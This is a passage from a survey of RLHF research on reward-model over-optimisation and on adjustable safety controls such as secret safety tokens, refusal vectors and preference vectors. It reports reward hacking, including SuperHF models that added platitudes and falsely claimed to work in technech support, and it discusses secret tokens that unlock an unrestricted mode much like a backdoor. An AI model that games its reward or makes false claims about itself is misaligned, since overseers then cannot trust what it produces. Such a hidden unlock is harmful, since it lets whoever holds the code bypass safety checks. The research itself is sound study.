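Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that more data helped after that, but they found no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the choice of a response as picking from many candidates with normally distributed quality. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the allowed KL divergence, $\sigma$ the spread of quality and $p$ the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

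$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first term in the minimum reflects how far the policy can move, and the second reflects how much can be learned from the comparisons. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If it grows more slowly, the developer misses some of the possible improvement, and if it grows faster, the extra movement mostly exploits errors in the reward model.

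They tested how the peak gold score depends on $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score reached when the proxy selected among them. A linear function of $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks for the smallest proxy and 97.2% for the largest. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

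The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than it looks from these percentages. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than the proposed formula when the labels were noisy. The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root.

Aouad and colleagues got similar fits for best-of-$n$ and for the target of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, which they approximated by reweighting the same 8,192 responses. They didn't train a policy, so the second result applies only to that target and excludes any effects of training with PPO or GRPO. They propose testing human preferences and policy training next.

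### Human judges in WebGPT

An older project compared selection and reinforcement learning with people as the final judges. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions from a Reddit forum by searching the web, collecting quotations and writing an answer that cites them. They first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons of answers and used it for PPO with a KL penalty and for best-of-64.

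People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitating model's 68% of the time. For the PPO model the figure was 58%. Choosing the best of 64 answers from the PPO model was little better than choosing from the imitating model. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons:

- Best-of-64 uses far more computation for each answer.
- With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites, and the reward model can judge what it found afterwards.
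- The reward model had learned mostly from answers by imitating models and best-of-$n$, so it may have been harder for best-of-$n$ to exploit than for PPO.
- PPO needs its settings tuned, and best-of-$n$ doesn't.
- PPO makes the model's answers less varied, which leaves less for selection to choose from.

Only the third reason concerns errors in the reward model, so the ten-point gap doesn't measure those errors. The gap also doesn't show that expert iteration would beat PPO, because the selection happened each time the model answered a question, and nobody trained a model on the selected answers.

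The third reason is still plausible. A second reward model, trained on separate data, predicted people's preferences for best-of-$n$ answers well. But Nakano and colleagues say they trusted it only for models that hadn't been trained against a reward model by reinforcement learning. PPO has no built-in limit on how far it can move from the original model, whereas best-of-64 has a divergence of at most 3.17, so it mostly picks the kind of answers the reward model was trained on.

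The experiment also compared best-of-64 with only one PPO model, which may have been some way from its peak. Gao and colleagues followed the whole curve and found that PPO reached the higher peak. The two results are compatible if WebGPT's PPO run stopped too early or too late, or if repeated attempts help unusually much when browsing the web.

### SuperHF's claim to game the reward less

*SuperHF* puts selection into training and adds protection against a flawed reward model. In each step, the model writes 16 responses to a prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model takes one training step on it. The loss is

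$$\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\pi) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,\pi),$$

where $\tilde p$ is the distribution of selected responses and $p_0$ the original model. If both terms cover whole responses, the policy that minimises this loss is a mixture with weights $1/(1+\beta)$ on $\tilde p$ and $\beta/(1+\beta)$ on $p_0$. With $\beta = 0.35$, every response keeps at least 26% of its original probability, however badly the reward model scores it. The effect is like that of mixing reference data into each round.

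The researchers started from LLaMA-7B and used a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters that predicted human choices 67% of the time. They often saw models exploit the reward model's errors. Some models added irrelevant platitudes to every response or claimed to work in technical support at a large company. Others continued the conversation by themselves, with the user and the assistant thanking each other, until the researchers cut off everything after the first reply.

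According to the paper, SuperHF "easily and favorably trades off high reward with low reward hacking". The main evidence is a measure of how similar a model's responses are, since a model that has found a high-scoring formula tends to repeat it. Without the KL term, SuperHF reached its highest rewards, but its responses became very similar. With $\beta = 0.35$, the reward was slightly lower and the similarity stayed close to the original model's.

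This shows that the KL term prevents collapse in SuperHF, but not that SuperHF games the reward less than PPO, because the paper's main results plot similarity only for SuperHF. The similarity measure also misses gaming that takes varied forms, such as confident false claims about different subjects. The paper's test reward model isn't a reliable check on gaming either. It was trained on the other half of the same preference data and usually agreed with the training reward model, so it probably shares many of its errors.

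GPT-4's more independent judgments are mixed. In 640 comparisons among eight models, the SuperHF model that started from an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA had the highest Elo rating. But the PPO model with the same starting point beat it 55% to 45% in direct comparisons. That result could easily be chance, because each of the 28 pairings had only about 23 comparisons on average. Both PPO models and the SuperHF model that started from plain LLaMA lost rating, and the researchers suspect that all three had over-optimised the reward.

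The evidence that SuperHF is easier to use is stronger. Across 100 runs with different settings, 37% of the PPO runs diverged and only 15.0% raised the reward, while 85.4% of the SuperHF runs raised it. But with good settings, the two methods were about equally stable over 20 random seeds. SuperHF also took about six times as long to train.

### Holding a score at the point where it stops helping

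If a reward model is useful only up to some score, a developer can make that score a constraint. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues did this for a reward with two components in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024). They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One component, METEOR, measured how closely GPT-2's line matched the real one in words, synonyms and phrasing. The other used a classifier to check whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information.

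The researchers trained models by PPO to maximise one component at a time, with no KL penalty. They tracked an average of other automatic measures of wording and variety as a stand-in for true quality, rather than having people judge the lines. In each case the average rose and then fell. They call the component's score when the average peaked its proxy point.

The two components are correlated, so raising one can also raise the other. The researchers therefore used the results of all the runs to fit quality as a function of both scores, and found where it was highest. This joint optimum differed from the two separate peaks, and using it as the target gave better results.

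Their best method, $\xi$-PPO, keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding each component's average score $\mathbb{E}[r_i]$ at its target $\theta_i$. In the ideal case, the solution is

$$\pi(y) \propto p_0(y)\,\exp\left(\sum_i \xi_i\, r_i(y)\right),$$

with each multiplier $\xi_i$ set so that the average score equals its target. This is RLHF's target distribution with a separate weight for each reward. If a score stays above its target, its multiplier can become negative, which Safe RLHF's cannot, and training then pushes the score back down.

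$\xi$-PPO ended with higher quality than PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers used ten runs to find the best weights for PPO, as many as they had used to find the targets. Its quality also held up better when they trained both methods three times as long. A version that treated the targets as minimums did nearly as well, but its intent score kept rising past the target. Another version, which maximised both rewards with the targets as upper limits, did worse, probably because training was less stable.

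The targets have to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low made quality level off too early, and setting them 10% too high brought over-optimisation back. Finding accurate targets takes many runs and repeated measurements of true quality. In a further experiment, a search algorithm adjusted the targets during a single run and still achieved strong results. It also needed regular measurements of true quality, which people would have to provide for a real assistant.

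This kind of target stops training near the peak of the curve but can't raise the peak much, because the reward model is no better than before. Like Safe RLHF's limit, it applies only to the average across responses, so individual responses can still score too high because of the reward model's errors.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) rebuilt Moskovitz and colleagues' method with a single reward model based on a language model, and used a gold model to find the proxy point. The function that Moskovitz and colleagues used to keep the multipliers between −1 and 1 made them adjust too slowly, so the multipliers stayed high after the policy had met the constraint. The newer paper clips them to that range instead.

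Selection also needs a stopping point. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theorem on when true reward starts to fall under best-of-$n$ and softer variants that sometimes pick a lower-scoring response. In a toy example where the true reward is known, its algorithm stops exactly at that point. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead makes selection more pessimistic, using one unchanged reward model. It cites evidence that combining several reward models reduces gaming but doesn't end it.

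### Wrong labels and impossible requests

With control codes, a wrong score becomes a wrong label. The effect depends on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern.

Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is flipped at random. A response that judges call good with probability $g$ is then labeled "good" with probability $\epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)g$. The table applies this formula to the four-answer example. The last column gives the share of responses that judges would approve.

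| Labels flipped | A | B | C | D | Approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 37.5% | 45% | 7.5% | 62.5% |
| 10% | 17.1% | 35.7% | 39.0% | 8.1% | 57.1% |
| 30% | 29.6% | 32.6% | 28.7% | 9.1% | 47.8% |
| 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 40% |

Random errors in the labels pull the model back towards the reference distribution. When half the labels are wrong, they carry no information, and the model's distribution is the same as the reference. The model becomes worse than the reference only if more than half the labels are wrong.

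The share of harmful text under the "good" label also depends on how common harmful text is overall. If a classifier misses a tenth of the harmful texts and labels everything else correctly, "good" text is 0.1% harmful when 1% of all texts are, but 9% harmful when half of them are. The same classifier may therefore be adequate for ordinary web pages but poor for responses to prompts meant to provoke abuse.

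Systematic errors are more serious than random ones. If the classifier recognises swearing but not polite insults, it labels the insults "good", and more data only teaches the model this wrong meaning of "good" more precisely. Still, conditional training on a fixed dataset produces polite insults only about as often as they occur in the text labelled "good". Reinforcement learning would produce more and more of them if they scored higher than honest replies.

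Quark loses some of this protection because it trains on new samples generated with the top token. These samples can correct errors in what the model has learned about a token, but not errors in the scorer. A response that exploits a scoring error gets the top token, and the next round of samples will contain more responses like it.

With numerical scores, a developer might ask for a 12 when the best training example scored 10. Bayes' rule then gives no answer, because it would divide zero by zero. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' guarantee also fails, since it depends on how often the requested score occurs in the data. The network will still write something, but it may treat 12 like 10 or exaggerate whatever distinguished the 10s from the 8s, such as length or enthusiasm. Nothing in its training makes it find a response that would score 12. If the scores are separate tokens, as in Quark,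 the developer can't request a 12 without adding a token the model has never seen.

The highest scores in the data are less reliable than the rest, because they include the responses that the scorer overrated most. Suppose true quality has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the scorer adds independent noise with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.5, both normally distributed. Responses that score 3 then have an average quality of only 2. So if a developer asks for a score of 3, even a model that follows the instruction perfectly will fall one point short in true quality, on average.

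Gao and colleagues list Decision Transformer among the methods they left for later work. They suggest measuring it by requesting a range of proxy scores and recording the gold score of the responses to each request. If the gold score levelled off or fell as the requested score rose, the point where this began would be the highest score worth requesting.

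## Should the balance be fixed in training or left adjustable?

A developer who trains with a limit on harm, or filters responses before fine-tuning, sets the balance between helpfulness and caution before releasing the model. A control code leaves that choice to whoever supplies the code.

The argument for fixing the balance in training is that people can test the result. If they judge 300 responses and find none harmful, they can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is no higher than about 1%. A model with five safety rules that can each be on or off has 32 settings, so testing each setting this way takes 9,600 judgments. Being 95% confident about all 32 at once takes about 20,600. If the setting is continuous, nobody can test every value.

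The case for leaving the balance adjustable is that no single setting suits everyone. An adult may want a horror story or an explanation of betting odds that a service for children should refuse, and countries have different laws. Ouyang and colleagues raised a version of this problem when they suggested conditioning models on the preferences of particular groups. A developer could instead train a separate model for each balance, but this soon becomes expensive.

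### Asking for several scores at once

In *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), training Llama 2 7B with PPO for five weightings of two rewards took 1,477 GPU hours. The paper's own method took 153 GPU hours and produced one model that accepts any weighting.

Like SteerLM, it fine-tunes the model on responses with several ratings in the prompt. Here the ratings are scores from reward models for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Few responses in the data score highly on more than one reward, so the model then writes new ones, using prompts that ask for the maximum score on every reward except one, which is given a random value. Further fine-tuning uses the responses that score above the 70th percentile on at least one reward.

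The system has to translate a user's weights into scores to request. Yang and colleagues request the maximum for any reward with at least an equal share of the weight, and reduce only the others. With two rewards, a user who gives 80% of the weight to helpfulness and 20% to humour gets a request for maximum helpfulness and a humour score 40% of the way up its range. In their experiments, this worked better than the more obvious method of setting each score in proportion to its weight, which would request 80% helpfulness and 20% humour for this user, and a mediocre response on both if the weights were equal. With equal weights, Yang and colleagues' method requests the maximum on both rewards, but the data may contain no such response, in which case the model has to extrapolate.

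On 2,000 test prompts, the method gave better combinations of scores than PPO or averaging the weights of separately trained models. But the scores came from reward models, not people. Some of the method's lead on summaries may also come from the starting point. Supervised fine-tuning had made the summaries less faithful to the original posts before PPO began, and Yang and colleagues suggest that their method did better because it retained the base model's strengths.

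In *Conditional Language Policy*, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) feed the weights into the network's parameters instead of describing them in the prompt, and report better trade-offs than earlier methods on two summarisation datasets. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts this kind of conditioning to let a user adjust the model's risk aversion.

### Switching between safety policies

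Laws and company rules are usually easier to write down than to express as scores. Si, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, therefore trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to switch between written policies. One policy was based on a US-centred list of 14 kinds of risk and the other on Chinese regulatory requirements.

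For each training prompt, the original model wrote three responses under the relevant policy: a safe and constructive one, an unrestricted one intended for red-teaming, and a refusal. Fine-tuning then taught the model to produce each kind of response after a token specific to that kind, with another token naming the policy. People supplied the policies but did not make the individual judgments.

An in-house classifier gave no points for an unsafe response, half marks for a refusal and full marks for a safe, constructive answer. With the tokens for constructive answers and the right policy, the combined model scored 97.45 out of 100 on English prompts and 95.13 on Chinese ones. Models trained for one language scored 97.55 and 95.03, so combining the policies barely changed the scores. The original Qwen3-8B scored 78.29 and 73.66. The researchers checked 2,540 of the classifier's judgments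 by hand and found that 97.5% were right.

These averages compare English prompts with Chinese ones. They don't show whether switching the policy would change the answer to the same question, which a company operating under two sets of laws would need to know.

### Adding restrictions one category at a time

*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model frozen and learns fewer than ten vectors for each category of content that an operator might restrict. The vectors go in front of the prompt, where the model would normally receive representations of words. With the alcohol vectors in place, the model should refuse requests about alcohol and answer everything else as usual. The other test categories were addiction, betting, horror and sex.

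Vectors that work alone can interfere with one another when combined. When the researchers trained each category's vectors separately, the rate of correct refusals fell to around 50% with two categories active and 33% with three. That is about what we would expect if only one category's vectors had any effect. Training on combinations fixed this. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of categories, so MOSAIC gives a fixed share of the training examples to pairs, another to triples, and so on.

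The vectors can also make the model refuse too much, because it may learn that any control vector means "refuse". For harmless requests, MOSAIC therefore adds the loss

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ctrl}}(\cdot\mid z, x)\big),$$

which penalises any difference between the model's output with the vectors $z$ and its output without them. This worked better than adding more harmless examples, which stopped helping once they were as numerous as the harmful ones. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B.

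| Method | Correct refusals, one category | Wrong refusals, one category | Correct refusals, four categories | Wrong refusals, four categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written instructions in the prompt | 76.7% | 10.2% | 44.5% | 13.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.4% | 7.3% | 98.9% | 6.1% |
| MOSAIC, five vectors per category | 99.8% | 4.3% | 100% | 1.8% |

With one category active, a 3-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 8.4% of requests. Operators can also add categories later. After two categories were added to an initial two, one at a time, the 8-billion-parameter model had a correct refusal rate of 99.8% and a wrong refusal rate of 2.8%.

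GPT-5 judged all these responses, and the test set had only 600 requests. They were ordinary requests that mainstream models answer, so the near-perfect figures are weak evidence of how well the vectors would work against someone trying to bypass them.

### Storing the balance as a change in the weights

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, used human preference labels from the Safe RLHF project. They trained four models with DPO, one each to be helpful, unhelpful, harmless and harmful, by swapping the preferred and rejected responses for the negative versions. Subtracting the unhelpful model's weights from the helpful one's gives a helpfulness vector $\phi_{\text{help}}$, and the other pair gives a harmlessness vector $\phi_{\text{harm}}$. The final weights are

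$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{harm}}\,\phi_{\text{harm}},$$

where the developer can change the two scaling factors $\eta$ in seconds, without further training.

People ranked this model's responses against those of three others. For helpfulness, its responses beat 77.5% of the alternatives, compared with 31.8% for Safe RLHF's. For harmlessness, Safe RLHF was slightly ahead, at 55.0% to 52.2%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the adjustable model also refused 10.1% of harmless factual questions, while Safe RLHF refused 21.2%. So Safe RLHF's extra caution made it less helpful, at least with the settings that Liang and colleagues used.

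Interference returns when a developer adds more vectors. Liang and colleagues made one vector for supportive counselling and one for honesty, and scored the combinations with learned preference models. The table shows the scores for Llama 3.2 3B.

| Vectors added | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Counselling | Honesty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
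| The same, with counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

Adding the counselling vector lowered the model's honesty score below its score with no vectors. Harmlessness also fell, from 3.59 to 2.67 with all four vectors, although its scaling factor had not changed. An operator who adds a preference therefore has to retest the existing ones.

### Moving the multiplier to generation time

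Safe RLHF sets the weight $\lambda$ on harm during training. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), the method in which Chittepu and colleagues choose among a frozen model's responses by $r - \lambda c$, keeps the limit but sets $\lambda$ afterwards. It finds the weight by minimising

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\right] + \lambda d.$$

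The slope of this function is $d$ minus the expected cost under the target policy for $\lambda$. Expected cost never rises as $\lambda$ grows, so a binary search over one stored set of responses can find the $\lambda$ at which expected cost equals the limit $d$. Changing the limit therefore doesn't require retraining the model. In the four-answer example, tightening the limit on harm from 5% to 2% raises $\lambda$ from 2.65 to 3.60 and lowers the average reward from 1.48 to 1.43.

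Chittepu and colleagues treat the calibrated weight as exact for methods that select whole responses, such as best-of-$n$, and as a heuristic for methods that steer each token. Even with best-of-$n$, responses can exceed the limit, because $g$ assumes the KL-penalised target distribution, which best-of-$n$ only approximates. At $\lambda = 2.65$, the harmful answer D has a combined score of 0.35, above A but below B and C. Best-of-$n$ then selects D 9% of the time with two samples and 3.7% with four, compared with the intended 5%. In the experiments, with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, the calibrated weight did keep responses within the limit.

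According to learned reward and cost models, best-of-$n$ with this weight had the best trade-off among the methods that left the model frozen. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF still did better overall. GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed whether $\lambda$ was 0, the calibrated 0.6 or 2. The researchers attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. A judge that doesn't separate the two qualities well would miss a trade-off between them. But the cost model may also be measuring something that matters little elsewhere, and only human raters could settle whether it is.

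With this method, an operator can recalibrate on its own prompts when a rule changes. However, it has to generate several samples per answer, and the limit still covers only the average cost. The frozen model can also still write everything the selector rejects, so the protection lasts only while the selector is running.

### Who can ask for unsafe text?

A model that has learned to write safe text after one code and unsafe text after another can produce either. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could request scores that lead to harmful text, and write that this problem affects "all conditional training methods". They recommend extra checks and filters.

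Si and colleagues rely on secrecy. Their tokens are random strings that the server adds to a system prompt users never see. With an invalid string, the model scored 90.83 for safety in English and 88.27 in Chinese, and with no system prompt it scored 93.97 and 91.51. Under their scoring rule, 90.83 means that at most about 9% of the English responses were unsafe, so a wrong string does not switch on the unrestricted mode. The researchers attribute this safe behavior to the original model's habits, but that model scored much lower, so some of the new safety training must have carried over.

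These two tests cover people who lack the code, but they don't measure how hard the code would be to obtain, and a secret kept on a server offers little protection once the weights are public. Si and colleagues did not release the model with the unrestricted mode, but the modes in the version they did release still differ widely in safety. A panel of three classifiers rated 96.7% of responses safe in the safest mode (constructive) and only 62.4% in the least safe (general assistance), compared with 70.8% for the original Qwen3-8B.

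A secret string that switches on harmful output also resembles a backdoor. Si and colleagues discuss research on backdoored models, or "sleeper agents", and say their own tokens are meant for deliberate use in secure systems that others can audit. The purpose does differ, but the mechanism is much the same.

| System | Who sets the balance | Least cautious setting | If the setting is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
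| Rewards-in-Context | Whoever writes the scores in the prompt | A request for a low harmlessness score | Not tested |
| Switchable safety tokens | The server's operator | Unrestricted mode, in the unreleased model | Somewhat lower safety scores |
| MOSAIC | Whoever adds the vectors | No added restrictions | The frozen model's usual behaviour |
| Preference vectors | Anyone with the weights and vectors | A negative factor for harmlessness | The base model's behaviour |
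| LARA | Whoever runs the selector | $\lambda = 0$, which ignores harm | The frozen model's usual behaviour |

Any number works as a scaling factor for a preference vector, so there is no invalid code to reject. Liang and colleagues found that negative factors reversed the effect, and recommend usage guidelines and safety checks for anyone who releases the vectors. A separate conditioning channel, like the one in *Steerable by Design*, makes it harder for a user's text to override a setting, but whoever controls the channel can still choose a bad setting.

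MOSAIC avoids much of the problem because its vectors are trained only to add refusals, so an attacker gains nothing by stealing them. But software might leave them out, and a child would then get the answers meant for adults. If the model were strict by default and needed a code to unlock more, leaving out the code would be safe, but people would have a reason to steal it.

If the balance is fixed in training, there is no code to steal, but further fine-tuning can undo it, as Maini and colleagues' experiments showed. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can combine the two approaches by using training to rule out what no customer should be able to unlock and leaving adjustable only the subjects on which laws and audiences reasonably differ. A leaked code would then expose the most permissive setting the developer had already judged acceptable, so that setting needs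 the most thorough testing.
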